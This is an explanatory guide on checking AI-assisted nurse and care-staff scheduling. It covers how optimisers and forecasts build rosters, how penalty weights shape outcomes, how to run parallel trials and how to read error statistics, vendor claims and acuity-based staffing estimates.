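# How workers and managers check AI scheduling and task assignment in care and staffing

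## What scheduling systems decide and how they reach a roster

Staff scheduling in care means deciding how many people a ward, clinic or home care team needs, who works when, and who steps in when someone is missing. A roster is the plan of who works which shift on which day. Head nurses and office staff long drew up rosters by hand, and many still do. Researchers have worked on computer-assisted scheduling since the 1950s, and the nurse scheduling problem took its present form in 1976. The task is hard because the number of possible rosters grows so quickly. If each of six nurses can work days, work nights or be off on each of seven days, there are more than 100 billion billion possible rosters, nearly all of them useless.

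### Forecast, optimiser and shift matching

Products sold as "AI scheduling" often contain several programs that do different jobs. *AI Staff Scheduling Software* (Suri, 2026), a vendor's article, describes a single product that forecasts how many staff each unit and shift will need, builds the schedule and helps to fill any gaps. *Unlocking Efficiency*, a promotional piece from America's Essential Hospitals, likewise groups models that predict demand with models that assign nurses to shifts. Anyone checking such a product has to assess each part separately, because evidence that the forecast is accurate doesn't show that the roster is good.

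A forecast of staffing need estimates how many nurses a shift will require. Hospitals have traditionally relied on professional judgement or simple volume rules, as McMahon, Plate and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development of a Data-Based Method for Predicting Nursing Workload*. Newer methods learn from records of past workload. A forecast needs to account for more than the number of patients. Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, name patients' acuity and dependency alongside ward occupancy. Many hospitals use an acuity score, which estimates how much nursing care a patient needs.

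*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of a learned forecast in a department that sees about 250 patients a day. The first prediction was made weeks ahead from basic information such as the day of the week and the time of day. The second was made one day ahead and added newer data, such as the number of patients already in the department and the weather forecast. The average error was 13.4 per cent for the early prediction and 12.1 per cent for the late one. The forecast did not assign nurses to shifts, and nursing leaders often could not act on the result. For the 7 am to 7 pm shifts, they reported following the recommendation 17.4 per cent of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 40.6 per cent of the time.

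The optimiser is software that searches possible rosters for one that follows the rules and has the lowest total penalty. One common technique, mixed-integer programming, represents each possible assignment as a variable that is either 1 or 0 and looks for the lowest-penalty combination the rules allow. Another, constraint programming, mainly looks for any combination that satisfies a set of logical conditions. In both techniques, the software applies rules that people have written.

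When a nurse calls in sick or a home care client needs a visit on Thursday, shift-matching software ranks or selects workers to fill the gap. *How AI Is Taking Over Healthcare Workforce Management*, by the staffing company ShiftMed, describes matching available clinicians to open shifts in real time, with a hospital's own float pool and per diem staff placed ahead of more expensive agency workers. Workers cannot tell from getting or not getting an offer whether the software used a few written rules (qualified, available, cheapest first) or a model that has learned who tends to accept shifts and turn up.

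Learned models and written rules go wrong in different ways. A learned forecast is always somewhat off, and it gets worse when conditions no longer resemble the records it was trained on. People have to compare its predictions with what happened to find the errors, because reading the model won't reveal them. A faulty written rule goes wrong in the same way every time. *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a hospital training unit. An optimiser scheduled 33 nurses over a week with two shifts a day, and one rule required each nurse to work at least four days. The nurses therefore had to work at least 132 shifts in total, although the minimum staffing of eight in the morning and three in the evening required only 77. Some shifts ended up with as many as 20 people. The search had worked properly, and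 the fault was the four-day minimum, which anyone on the unit could have read and questioned. When the team lowered it to two days, they got a more efficient roster.

The same team also trained a neural network to assign shifts by trial and reward, but after a million rounds of training it had still not settled on a reliable method. More often, a learned component supplies input to a rule-based one. Jha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling*, predicted from past schedules whether each clinician would be available on each day, then passed the probabilities to an optimiser. Their basic prediction model was right 78 per cent of the time on simulated data. Because such predictions can be wrong, an optimiser that uses them can follow every written rule and still put someone on a day they cannot work. One advantage of this arrangement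 is that a checker can test the prediction and the optimisation separately.

There is little research on how systems that learn from data perform in everyday rostering. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad (2026), in *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, found 14 primary studies of AI in managing nursing staff, four of them on scheduling. Of these four, one was conceptual, two were pilots, and one covered a system in routine use but did not rigorously measure its performance. The review left out software that only applies fixed rules, so its count doesn't include studies of conventional scheduling programs.

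### Six nurses, seven days

A very small ward can show how an optimiser reaches a roster. Six nurses, A to F, cover seven days. Each day shift needs two nurses and each night shift needs one. Only A, B and C may take charge at night. No one may work a day shift straight after a night shift, or more than one shift a day. These are hard constraints, rules the roster must not break.

The ward also has two soft constraints, which are preferences the roster may break for a penalty. Refusing a request for a day off has a penalty weight of 10 points, and each night a nurse works beyond two has a weight of 3. The optimiser searches for the permitted roster with the lowest total penalty.

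Suppose that nobody asks for a day off. There are seven nights, and only three nurses can take them. If each worked at most two, they would cover six, so at least one nurse must work a third. No roster can therefore score below 3 points. One that scores exactly 3 does exist:

| Nurse | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | night | night | night | – | – | – | – | 3 |
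| B | day | day | – | night | night | – | – | 2 |
| C | day | day | – | – | – | night | night | 2 |
| D | – | – | day | – | day | day | day | 0 |
| E | – | – | day | day | – | day | – | 0 |
| F | – | – | – | day | day | – | day | 0 |

A better program would not have removed A's third night, because with these staff and these rules somebody has to work it. This doesn't explain why A got it rather than B or C, since a roster with either of them in that position would also score 3. The ward can eliminate the penalty outside the software, by training a fourth nurse to qualify for nights. Four nurses working two nights each can cover eight, so the minimum penalty falls to 0.

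The table also shows why each week's roster depends on the one before. C finishes on Sunday night and cannot work the day shift on the following Monday, so the ward cannot repeat this roster. Ceschia, Dang and colleagues (2015), in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)*, built the same difficulty into their contest for scheduling programs. Each week's problem came with a history file that recorded every nurse's last shift and running totals of shifts and weekends worked.

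If C asks for the whole week off, A and B must share seven nights, and the best roster has a penalty of 9 points for three nights above the limit. Putting C on one of those nights would remove 3 points and add 10, so the optimiser grants the entire request. Because every extra night adds the same penalty, a split of four nights and three scores 9 points, and so does a split of five and two. Many systems therefore use a penalty that rises more steeply as the breach grows. In *A Constraint-directed Local Search Approach to Nurse Rostering Problems* (2009), a deviation of one, two, three or four shifts from the weekly range adds 1, 4, 9 or 16 points. If the ward squared each person's extra nights in the same way before multiplying by 3, the four–three split would score 15 and the five–two split 27, so the optimiser would give B a third night.

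Sometimes no roster satisfies every hard constraint. If A is on leave all week and B and C are both away on Thursday, nobody qualified to take charge is available on Thursday night. The software can report that no roster exists, or it can use relaxation, which means treating a hard constraint as soft. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a switch for this. If the ward sets a penalty of 1,000 points for a night without a qualified nurse, the optimiser can put D, who is not qualified, in charge on Thursday, give B and C three nights each and return a total of 1,006. The roster looks like any other on the screen, and only a breakdown of the total shows that 1,000 of those points are the penalty for Thursday night.

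Somebody decides which rules are hard constraints. Ceschia and colleagues made minimum staffing a hard constraint and added a penalty of 30 points for each nurse short of the higher, optimal level. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (2023) makes staffing cover a soft constraint. That model penalizes a shift with too few nurses but still permits it, so a manager who reads "all hard constraints satisfied" cannot conclude that every shift is covered.

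### Four questions for a check

Workers and managers can check whether a roster follows the rules, meets patients' needs, and is fair, and whether its aims are the right ones. Software can do less of the work for each check than for the one before it.

Checking whether a roster follows the rules is largely a matter of counting. Ceschia and colleagues gave contestants a validator, a separate program that counts a finished roster's breaches of each hard constraint and adds up the penalties for each soft one. Their sample output shows no hard-constraint breaches and a total penalty of 1,695 points, 70 of them for preferences. Each shift that a nurse had asked not to work adds 10 points, so the roster included seven of these. A validator checks only the finished roster, so it works equally well whether an optimiser, a head nurse or a chatbot produced it.

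A language model is most useful in rostering when it sets up the problem for a conventional solver. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) tested a language model on 15 nurse rostering problems written in ordinary English. When asked for the roster itself, the model broke a hard constraint or produced no roster in 13 of the 15. When asked to write code for a solver, it had no failures, with nine rosters optimal and the other six within two points of optimal. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models that wrote schedules without a solver. On problems from an earlier nurse rostering competition, the models kept the hard constraints in an average of 97 per cent of easy cases but only 1.7 per cent of hard ones. On the hard cases in a second, simpler collection, the two best models managed 88.5 per cent and six managed none. For some models, listing the same rules in a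 different order changed how many the schedule broke. A manager who buys a product with a chat window should find out whether the language model writes the roster or only sets up the problem for a solver.

Even a good validator can still miss errors, because it tests only the rules someone has entered and relies on the staff records being correct. If B's authorisation to take charge at night lapsed last month but the staff file still lists it, the roster in the table passes.

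The optimiser takes patients' needs as a given input. For the six-nurse ward, that input was two nurses by day and one by night. The validator can confirm that two nurses are on the roster for Tuesday, but it cannot check whether two will be enough for the patients there. A forecast can only estimate the need, and its error becomes known afterwards. Nurses on the shift may well have better information than either program.

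Software can also count how burdens are shared, but someone has to specify which burdens to count and over what period. Over four weeks, A could work a third night every week, for a total of 12 nights against 8 each for B and C. If the third night rotates among them, the totals are 10, 9 and 9. The penalty is 12 points either way, because the ward's rule applies to one week at a time. The table also has D working both Saturday and Sunday, which adds no penalty because nobody wrote a rule about weekends.

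The weights set the roster's aims, so changing a weight can change the roster. Suppose the penalty for refusing each day of C's requested week off drops from 10 points to 2. Granting the full request still gives a total penalty of 9. Refusing two of the seven days adds 4 points, plus 3 for the one extra night that remains, and this total of 7 is the lowest possible. C therefore now works two nights, although the staff, the hard constraints and the software are unchanged. Each roster is optimal for its own weights. The calculation cannot show that 10 is a better penalty than 2, because the penalty is one of its inputs.

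Published weights differ just as widely. The competition rules of Ceschia and colleagues give a 10-point penalty for assigning a nurse a shift they asked not to work. *Comparative Analysis of GPGPU based ACO and PSO Algorithm for Employee Scheduling* (2022) gives requested days off a weight of 0 and skilled shifts a weight of 10,000. With a weight of 0, a nurse's request can be entered and stored but has no effect on the roster. A system can instead rank the aims in tiers, so that no gain on a lower tier can make up for a loss on a higher one. This avoids negotiating weights within a combined total, but someone still has to decide the order of the tiers.

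Plain-language interfaces can hide this choice. Goel and colleagues replaced the numerical weights in their nurse problems with phrases such as "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers" and let each method assign its own numbers to them. A head nurse who types "strongly prefers" into a similar product may be letting the software decide how many extra nights a colleague's day off is worth, and may never see the number.

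Some aims are built into a scheduling tool before it reaches the ward, so they never appear as a weight on the ward's screen. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an article on nurse staffing, argues that some of the most capable staffing tools already aim to reduce labour cost, within limits set by recorded indicators of care. In the emergency department that Hu and colleagues studied, hourly staffing costs fell by $162 after allowing for patient volume and other factors, while the average wait rose from 0.49 to 0.55 hours, or by about four minutes. Most other measures of patient flow showed no significant change. A hospital could reasonably accept that exchange or refuse it and spend the money on nurses, and the forecast would be equally accurate either way.

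## Deciding whether to rely on the system

Relying on a scheduling system means publishing its rosters, or sending out its shift offers, without redoing the work by hand. People's opinions of a system are poor evidence of how often its rosters contain errors, and much of the research on trust in scheduling systems measures opinion. A ward or home care agency can easily decide on the same basis, because nurses liked the demonstration or another hospital is pleased with the product. Opinions still matter, because staff who dislike a system will find ways around it.

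### What people base their trust on

Four online focus groups, held in German-speaking Switzerland in May and June 2024, provide a detailed account of what care workers expect from AI scheduling. The participants were nurses, nursing aides, temporary staff and people who plan rosters, from hospitals, nursing homes and home care. They had not yet used an AI scheduling system. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of participants as 21 in its summary and 22 in its results. Renggli and colleagues, in another report on the same discussions, count 21.

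Participants' hopes for scheduling software came largely from frustration with rosters made by people. The rules were formally the same for everyone, but many participants found the planning opaque or inconsistent. One hospital had let staff schedule themselves, but the same people often still got the unpopular shifts. Participants hoped that software would be neutral, and one hospital nurse thought planners would be under less pressure if decisions no longer felt personal. Participants wanted the software to allow for childcare, qualifications and supervisory duties, and to let someone on a 50 per cent contract work 40 per cent for a while and make up the hours later. They also wanted it to take earlier weeks into account when distributing home care clients.

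Participants in a study by Renggli and colleagues feared that a technical failure would leave a team stranded, that out-of-date records would cause errors in the roster, and that a program would not detect when a colleague was worn out. They wanted people to make the final decisions. Of the 21 participants, 18 stressed fairness and participation, and 16 wanted flexibility and autonomy. Thirteen saw potential in AI, while eight were concerned about its reliability or the loss of human oversight.

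These counts are weak evidence about nurses in general, because the participants were volunteers and a few confident speakers can steer a group. Gerlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations of AI may have shaped the answers, and they worked from notes on a shared board without analysing the recordings in full. The discussions are more useful as a list of things to test. For example, a ward can check whether its staff records are up to date.

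In SocietyByte's *AI-assisted Shift Planning in Healthcare*, two members of the Swiss team argue that employees trust a roster only when they can understand the logic behind it. That is plausible, but the focus groups had no system to test it on. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that nurses in a Taiwanese hospital who made more use of explanations were more satisfied, though satisfied nurses may be more willing to read them. Understanding the logic also doesn't guarantee a good roster. In the Swiss team's own test, a four-day minimum put up to 20 people on a shift, even though the rule was very easy to understand.

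People can be satisfied with a roster for reasons unrelated to how it was calculated. *The effect of schedule management empowerment on hospital attractivity and nurses' loyalty*, a French study that did not involve AI, found that 81 per cent of the nurses who helped to devise schedules were satisfied. Notice also mattered, as three-quarters of the nurses whose schedules were confirmed 15 days ahead were dissatisfied, while all of those with three to six months' notice were satisfied. If a hospital introduces software and starts giving longer notice at the same time, satisfaction may well rise, but the hospital could have given longer notice without the software.

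Workers can rate one way of assigning work as fairer than another even when both follow the same rule. The clearest evidence comes from warehouses. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports field experiments in which workers received their pick lists, the lists of goods to collect, either from a machine that ostensibly used an algorithm or from a human distributor. The underlying rule was the same in both cases, but workers rated the algorithmic assignment as fairer and picked faster. The difference in ratings must therefore have come from what workers believed about who, or what, was choosing. Nurses might judge a roster more closely, because a month of night shifts matters more than a pick list. Still, a ward that asks its staff whether a new system is fairer may hear yes even if the system distributes shifts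 exactly as the head nurse did.

Hospital studies often ask staff how they feel about a system. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* reports that 113 of 128 nursing staff were satisfied with the fairness of "performance distribution" under the new system, against 78 of 126 in the control group. That is a large difference in satisfaction, but a reader would need to see what each person received to know whether the distribution itself had become more even.

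Managers also have doubts about these systems. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (OECD, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It covered many industries and many kinds of management software, so its findings are not specific to care rosters. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but a little over a quarter reported each of three concerns: it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, they could not easily follow the software's logic, and the software did too little to protect workers' health. Accountability is for the organisation to settle, but a ward can investigate the software's logic and how well it protects workers' health before committing to it.

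### What one hospital's figures can support

*Shift nurses' work quality and job satisfaction* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares manual rosters from December 2022 for 14 wards at Inha University Hospital in Korea with rosters made by the hospital's own AI scheduling system in December 2023. It also reports a survey of 253 shift nurses. This is better evidence than a focus group because much of it consists of counts from actual rosters.

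Most of the counts changed in ways nurses would want. The later rosters had fewer night-off-evening sequences, in which a nurse finishes a night shift, has one day off, and returns for an evening shift. The nurse may spend much of that day off asleep. Nurses had more runs of at least two days off, including after consecutive nights, and more Sundays and whole weekends off. They worked fewer weekday shifts at unsocial hours. The system also put fewer nurses with less than a year's experience on day shifts.

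The calendar could account for part of this. December 2022 had four Sundays and December 2023 had five. A nurse who always had half her Sundays off would go from 2 free Sundays to 2.5, a 25% rise, with no change in how the ward made its rosters. December 2023 also had one weekday fewer, which would tend to lower a raw count of unsocial weekday shifts. A repeat of the comparison could correct for the extra Sunday by counting free Sundays as a share of all Sundays in the month.

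Comparing the same wards a year apart is unreliable without a group of wards that kept the manual method, because staff numbers, patient load and the hospital's policy on nights can all change in that time. A hospital that hires more nurses can give them more weekends off even if it still schedules by hand. The possible improvement also depends on how good the schedules were before the software. *Determinants of Night‐Shift Scheduling Quality for Nurses in Korea* found that 95.7 per cent of nurses' schedules complied with a minimum of 48 hours' rest after two or more consecutive nights, and it cites an earlier study that found compliance of 68 to 78.1 per cent. Software could improve compliance much more on a ward at 68 per cent than on one at 96 per cent, where almost all schedules already comply.

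The drop in inexperienced nurses on day shifts is hard to interpret on its own. If the ward had as many first-year nurses as before and they worked as many shifts in total, they must have worked more evenings and nights, when there may be fewer senior colleagues to ask. If the ward had fewer first-year nurses in 2023, the drop reflects recruitment. Counts for the other shifts would show which explanation is correct.

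The survey half of the study again depends partly on how much nurses like the system. Satisfaction with the system, its perceived convenience and the number of night-off-evening sequences together accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in job satisfaction. The first two are opinions about the system, and nurses who are content at work may rate everything more favourably. The survey also asked whether the system was fair, but Kang and colleagues do not list perceived fairness among the three factors. Five of the seven authors work in the hospital's nursing department and the other two at its university's nursing school, so an independent replication would be very useful.

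Such a replication would be one of few studies of its kind. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad's review found no scheduling system in routine use with rigorously measured performance, and they added no studies when they searched again in August 2026. The Inha comparison makes it reasonable to think that such a system can produce rosters with decent rest across a whole hospital. A ward elsewhere would still need to run a trial to find out how often its rosters will contain a serious error.

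### Running a trial beside the manual roster

In a parallel trial, the system and the head nurse each draw up a roster for the same period. Staff work only the head nurse's version, so the system's mistakes harm nobody. Both should use the requests, leave and staff records as they stood on the same day, and the head nurse should finish before seeing the system's version. Someone should save the system's first roster before anyone corrects it, then log each correction and the time it took. Otherwise the head nurse's work will be counted as part of the system's performance.

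The same method works for shift matching. The care coordinator, who assigns aides to clients in a home care agency, fills each gap as usual, while the system logs its choice without sending it to anyone. The log shows whether the system picked someone qualified and free, but not whether that person would have accepted the shift.

The ward has to define a serious error before the first trial roster appears, because people can find reasons to excuse an error once they have seen it. The person who plans the rosters and someone who works them should write the definition together. For the six-nurse ward in the earlier example, it would include any breach of a hard constraint and any shift assigned during approved leave. A refused request for a day off would be disappointing but would not count as a serious error. An error caused by an out-of-date staff record should count in full, since the system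 will use the same records when it goes live.

Evidence on fatigue can help to place shift patterns that could go on either side of the line. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses*, fitted 273 Korean nurses with sleep trackers for 14 days. They used a mathematical model to estimate fatigue as the number of hours a nurse has to stay awake while the pressure to sleep is above a threshold. Three day shifts in a row produced 0.4 hours of modelled fatigue, and three night shifts produced 25 hours. An evening shift followed by two day shifts produced 7.5 hours, although nurses slept only about two hours less in total than with three day shifts. In those hospitals an evening shift ends at 11 pm and a day shift starts at 7 am, which leaves eight hours to travel, eat and sleep.

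These figures are model estimates, and nearly 96 per cent of the nurses lived without children, so actual sleep after a night shift could be shorter on a ward with many parents. The estimates are still a reason at least to count quick returns, meaning gaps of less than 11 hours between shifts. Kim and colleagues observe that automated rostering systems focus on operational constraints and staffing requirements and do not explicitly account for fatigue, so a ward shouldn't expect the product's quality score to include it.

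A trial limited to quiet months tests very little, because almost any method can fill a roster when everybody is available. The trial should cover the summer holidays, a winter peak in sickness, and a month when several new nurses start or several experienced ones have left. Waiting for these can take a year, but a ward can save time by replaying past months, as long as the system gets only the requests and staff records that existed when the head nurse made the original roster. At least one month should be impossible to fill within the rules, as in the earlier example of a Thursday night with nobody qualified, so that the ward can see whether the system reports the problem or relaxes a rule without reporting it.

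Both rosters then go through the same counts, preferably by someone who doesn't know which is which.

| Measure | How to count it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | Rosters with at least one, by the written definition | Errors corrected before anyone logged them |
| Quick returns | Gaps of less than 11 hours between shifts, per nurse | A good average that hides one nurse with many |
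| Runs of nights | Runs of three or more, per nurse | Runs that cross from one roster into the next |
| Free weekends | Share of the weekends in the period | Months with different numbers of weekends |
| Requests | Share granted, by nurse | Staff who have stopped asking |
| Experience mix | First-year nurses on each type of shift | Fewer on days but more on nights |
| Planning time | Minutes for data entry, running and corrections | Work moved from the head nurse to the staff |

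An optimiser tends to score well on any measure that has a penalty weight, so the table should include some measures that are not in the software's settings. The result is more convincing if the system matches the manual roster on those too. The comparison can also favour the head nurse, because someone who knows that a colleague is counting quick returns will probably schedule fewer of them. Manual rosters from before the trial can help show whether this happened.

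A parallel trial cannot show how many people would have called in sick, asked to swap shifts or complained, because nobody works the system's rosters. To find out, one ward has to use the system's rosters, with a head nurse who can still make one by hand when the software is down. The Swiss participants worried about depending on the technology, so it may be worth rehearsing such a failure once, on an ordinary weekday.

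### What 30 clean rosters prove

If a trial covers 30 rosters and none contains a serious error, that is still too few rosters to conclude that serious errors hardly ever happen. If each roster independently has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| True rate of rosters with a serious error | Chance that 30 trial rosters show none |
|---|---|
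| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

A system that gets one roster in 20 seriously wrong would pass this trial of 30 rosters about one time in five. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate only if it would produce a result with no serious errors less than 5 per cent of the time. For 30 rosters, that rules out rates above 9.5 per cent. The rule of three is a quick way to estimate this cut-off. After *n* trials with no error, it is about 3 divided by *n*, which here is 3/30, or 10 per cent.

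On a single ward with a monthly roster, a 10 per cent error rate would mean a serious error roughly every ten months. A hospital with 14 wards, as in the Inha study, makes 168 monthly rosters a year and could expect about 17 with serious errors. The true rate may be far lower. The trial can't rule out 10 per cent, but it gives no reason to think the rate is that high. To lower the upper limit to 1 per cent, the hospital would need 300 rosters with no serious errors, which would take one ward 25 years or 30 wards ten months.

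Spreading the trial over many wards is quicker, but the rosters may then be less independent than the calculation assumes. Ten wards that share one set of rules and one staff database will tend to share errors. If the database lists a nurse's lapsed qualification as current, any ward that uses that nurse could assign them work they are no longer qualified to do. If no such case arises during the trial, the error will go unnoticed in all ten wards. Thirty rosters from ten similar wards in three quiet months are therefore weaker evidence than thirty from different wards and seasons.

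One serious error in the 30 rosters raises the upper limit to about 15 per cent. Comparing the two methods takes even more data. Two serious errors in the manual rosters and none in the system's would be only weak evidence that the system is safer, because if both methods were equally prone to error, two errors among 60 rosters would both be in the manual ones about one time in four.

The arithmetic matters most for errors that only a person would notice. If a program can detect a serious error, such as a day shift straight after a night, a separate validator can check every roster before publication, so nobody needs to estimate the error rate from a sample. The 10 per cent limit then applies to the errors the validator would miss, such as a lapsed qualification or a night shift shared by two colleagues whom the head nurse would never pair. If a good validator would catch most of the errors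 found in a trial, a ward might reasonably go ahead with one in place. Otherwise, somebody has to keep reading every roster closely, and much of the promised time saving disappears.

A ward should also write down its conditions for stopping before the trial starts, when nobody has yet spent months on the project. It might pause the trial after any serious error until someone has found the cause, and end it if the same error returns after a fix. It might also stop if correcting the rosters takes longer than making them by hand for two periods in a row. After a fix or an update that changes the rules, the weights or a learned model, the count of clean rosters should go back to zero, because the earlier ones came from a different system. A purely cosmetic update doesn't need a reset. The same conditions should stay in force after the system goes live, with the manual roster as the agreed fallback.

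### What to ask a vendor to show

A vendor who reports no errors should be able to say how many rosters were checked, on what kinds of ward, and whose definition of an error was used. If 12 rosters contained no serious errors, the true rate of rosters with serious errors could still be more than 20 per cent. The buyer should ask for both the software's original rosters and the versions that went to staff, since the differences show how much work head nurses at existing customers are still doing. If the vendor offers satisfaction scores, the buyer can ask for matching counts of nights, weekends and quick returns before and after the software was introduced, and for staffing levels in both periods.

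A buyer learns more from watching the system build a roster for one of the ward's own difficult past months, with names removed, than from a demonstration on the vendor's example ward. The vendor's staff should not adjust the settings during the test. The buyer should then ask to see every hard constraint, every penalty weight and a breakdown of the final total, and ask what the system does when no valid roster exists. If part of the product was trained on data, the buyer needs to know whose data it was. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model trained on hospital data may not be fair in home care or nursing homes.

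Buyers may also want to ask the vendor for a customer who stopped using the product, and find out why. Published studies and reference customers come mostly from organizations that kept the system, so those that dropped it may know more about how it fails. The contract should allow the parallel trial, require advance notice of updates, and give the buyer the right to export the rosters and the log of corrections.

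## Checking the staffing need behind the roster

A roster can pass every check even if the required number of nurses is too low, because the optimiser and the validator both take that number as given. A parallel trial won't expose the mistake either, since the system's roster and the head nurse's are both built from the same number.

### From patients to minutes of care

The simplest way to estimate staffing need is to apply a fixed ratio of patients to nurses, which treats every patient as equal work. Ren, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward*, measured how much nursing time patients needed on one ward in China. Excluding the day of surgery and the day after, patients needed about 57 minutes of nursing in 24 hours if they were in the lighter of two groups and about 205 minutes if they were in the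 heavier one. Twenty patients on that ward could therefore need between about 19 and 68 hours of nursing a day, depending on how many were in each group.

An acuity score accounts for this difference. *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) examines the tool that most acute hospitals in England use. At least once a day, someone on the ward, often the nurse in charge, sorts the patients into five groups according to how ill they are and how much they depend on nurses. Each group has a multiplier, the number of full-time posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, with an allowance for holidays, study leave and sickness. The multipliers for all the patients add up to the number of nursing staff the ward should employ. The tool was designed to set the number of posts, but hospitals increasingly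 use the same ratings to set daily staffing.

University Hospital Zurich counts tasks instead. Nurses record what they do for each patient, and the software assigns each activity a standard time, which nurses can usually correct. McMahon and colleagues built their forecast on about 11 million of these entries. Some newer systems take their data from the patient record. Kaiser Permanente's *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, a statement from the US health system's contract talks with its nurses, describes one, Epic Acuity. Nurses still have to enter much of the information, so the score depends on how completely and promptly they chart.

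The estimate also has to allow for staff who won't come in. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a German prototype that forecasts patients' care needs for the next 30 days and separately uses past sick leave to predict unplanned absences. Wards usually prepare rosters four to ten weeks ahead, so a 30-day forecast doesn't reach most of a new roster and is more useful for changing an existing one.

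An average absence figure can be misleading. If each of 12 nurses has a 5 per cent chance of being off sick, the average absence is 0.6 of a nurse, which a planner might round down to zero. Yet at least one of the 12 will be off sick on 46 per cent of shifts. With 13 on the roster, fewer than 12 will turn up on about 14 per cent of shifts. These figures assume that nurses fall ill independently, but colleagues infect each other, so a ward will sometimes lose three or four at once.

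### From minutes of care to nurses

Rollwagen and colleagues' prototype counts all 480 minutes of a nurse's eight-hour shift as care time, so a forecast of 4,320 minutes of care would require 9 nurses. If breaks and handover take up a fifth of the shift, each nurse has only 384 minutes for patients. The ward would then need 11.25 nurses, which rounds up to 12.

Now suppose that the forecast is wrong by 10 per cent in either direction.

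| Care patients turn out to need | Nurses at 480 minutes each | Nurses at 384 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,888 minutes (10% below forecast) | 8.1, so 9 | 10.1, so 11 |
| 4,320 minutes (as forecast) | 9 | 11.25, so 12 |
| 4,752 minutes (10% above forecast) | 9.9, so 10 | 12.4, so 13 |

The forecast error changes the requirement by about one nurse, while the capacity assumption changes it by two or three. Patients would have to need 25 per cent more care than forecast to raise the requirement as much as the lower capacity does. At the lower capacity, a ward that planned for nine nurses is still two short even if patients need 10 per cent less care than forecast.

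With nine nurses on duty, the ward is 864 minutes of care short. That is 96 minutes per nurse, exactly the time each nurse is given for breaks and handover. Nurses could provide all the care by giving up both, so the shortage may show up in missed breaks before it does in patients' records.

The 480-minute figure did no harm in the prototype, which ran partly on mock data and scheduled no real shifts. McMahon and colleagues also worked with eight-hour shifts, but treated 360 minutes as roughly one nurse's work when they defined a change in workload worth planning for. At 360 minutes per nurse, the example ward needs exactly 12 nurses.

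A ward can measure its own capacity by recording for a week how long breaks, handovers and other duties away from patients take. It also needs to know what the minutes of care already include. The Safer Nursing Care Tool's multipliers, for example, cover ancillary work as well as direct care, so subtracting ancillary work from each nurse's capacity would count it twice. A vendor should be able to supply both figures easily, and a manager should ask for them before spending time on the forecast.

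### How precise the estimates are

Griffiths and colleagues collected a year of daily ratings from 81 wards in four English hospitals. The tool's handbook recommends at least 20 days of ratings for setting the number of posts, so the team repeatedly drew 20-day samples from each ward's data to see how much the estimate varied. The margin of error ranged from 0.6 to 13.5 per cent and averaged 4.1 per cent, or about one and a half full-time posts in either direction. The estimate was within one post for only 27 of 86 units (a ward that changed its function during the year counted as two). With 40 days of ratings, it was within one post for 56 of the 86. A ward that already rates its patients every day can use the longer period without extra work.

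These margins describe only how much the estimate would change with a different sample of days. If the multipliers are too low, even a year of ratings will give a precise figure that is too low. Griffiths and colleagues mention a case in which a new system doubled the staffing estimate for low-acuity wards, so the choice of tool can matter far more than the number of days.

The team checked whether the recommended level was adequate by comparing it with the judgement of the nurse in charge. For each hour of registered nurse time per patient per day that a ward fell short, the odds of the nurse reporting enough staff for good care were 11 per cent lower, and the odds of reporting necessary care left undone were 14 per cent higher. The score follows nurses' judgement to some extent, although the same person usually supplied both. Nurses became steadily more likely to report enough staff as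 staffing rose above the recommended level, with no threshold at that level, so a manager can't treat it as the point where a ward becomes safe. Nurses on surgical wards were also less likely to report enough staff than those on other wards with the same shortfall, which suggests that one set of multipliers doesn't suit every ward.

Meredith and colleagues trained a model to reproduce this tool's ratings from routine hospital data. Its average error was 4.9 per cent, with almost no overall tendency to be high or low. For 95 per cent of the ratings, the prediction was within 0.21 posts per patient. On a ward with 20 patients and a typical need of about 33 posts, that allows an error of four posts either way. These results exclude the two wards with the worst predictions, a surgical high-care unit and a private patient unit. Because the model learned from nurses' ratings, it will also have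 learned any habitual errors in them. Meredith and colleagues suspect that some nurses placed patients in too high a group, perhaps to get more staff.

Ren and colleagues' model estimates nursing time directly. In a later test on 357 patients, 89 per cent needed an amount of care within the predicted range, as did 14 of the 19 patients in the heaviest surgical group. The model's accuracy in classifying patients on the day of surgery and the day after fell from 92.6 per cent on the original data to 75.3 per cent on the later patients. The team then used the later results to adjust the predicted hours, so the adjusted figures need testing on new patients. A hospital buying an acuity score learned from data should ask for results from patients treated after the developers had finished the model, preferably in another hospital.

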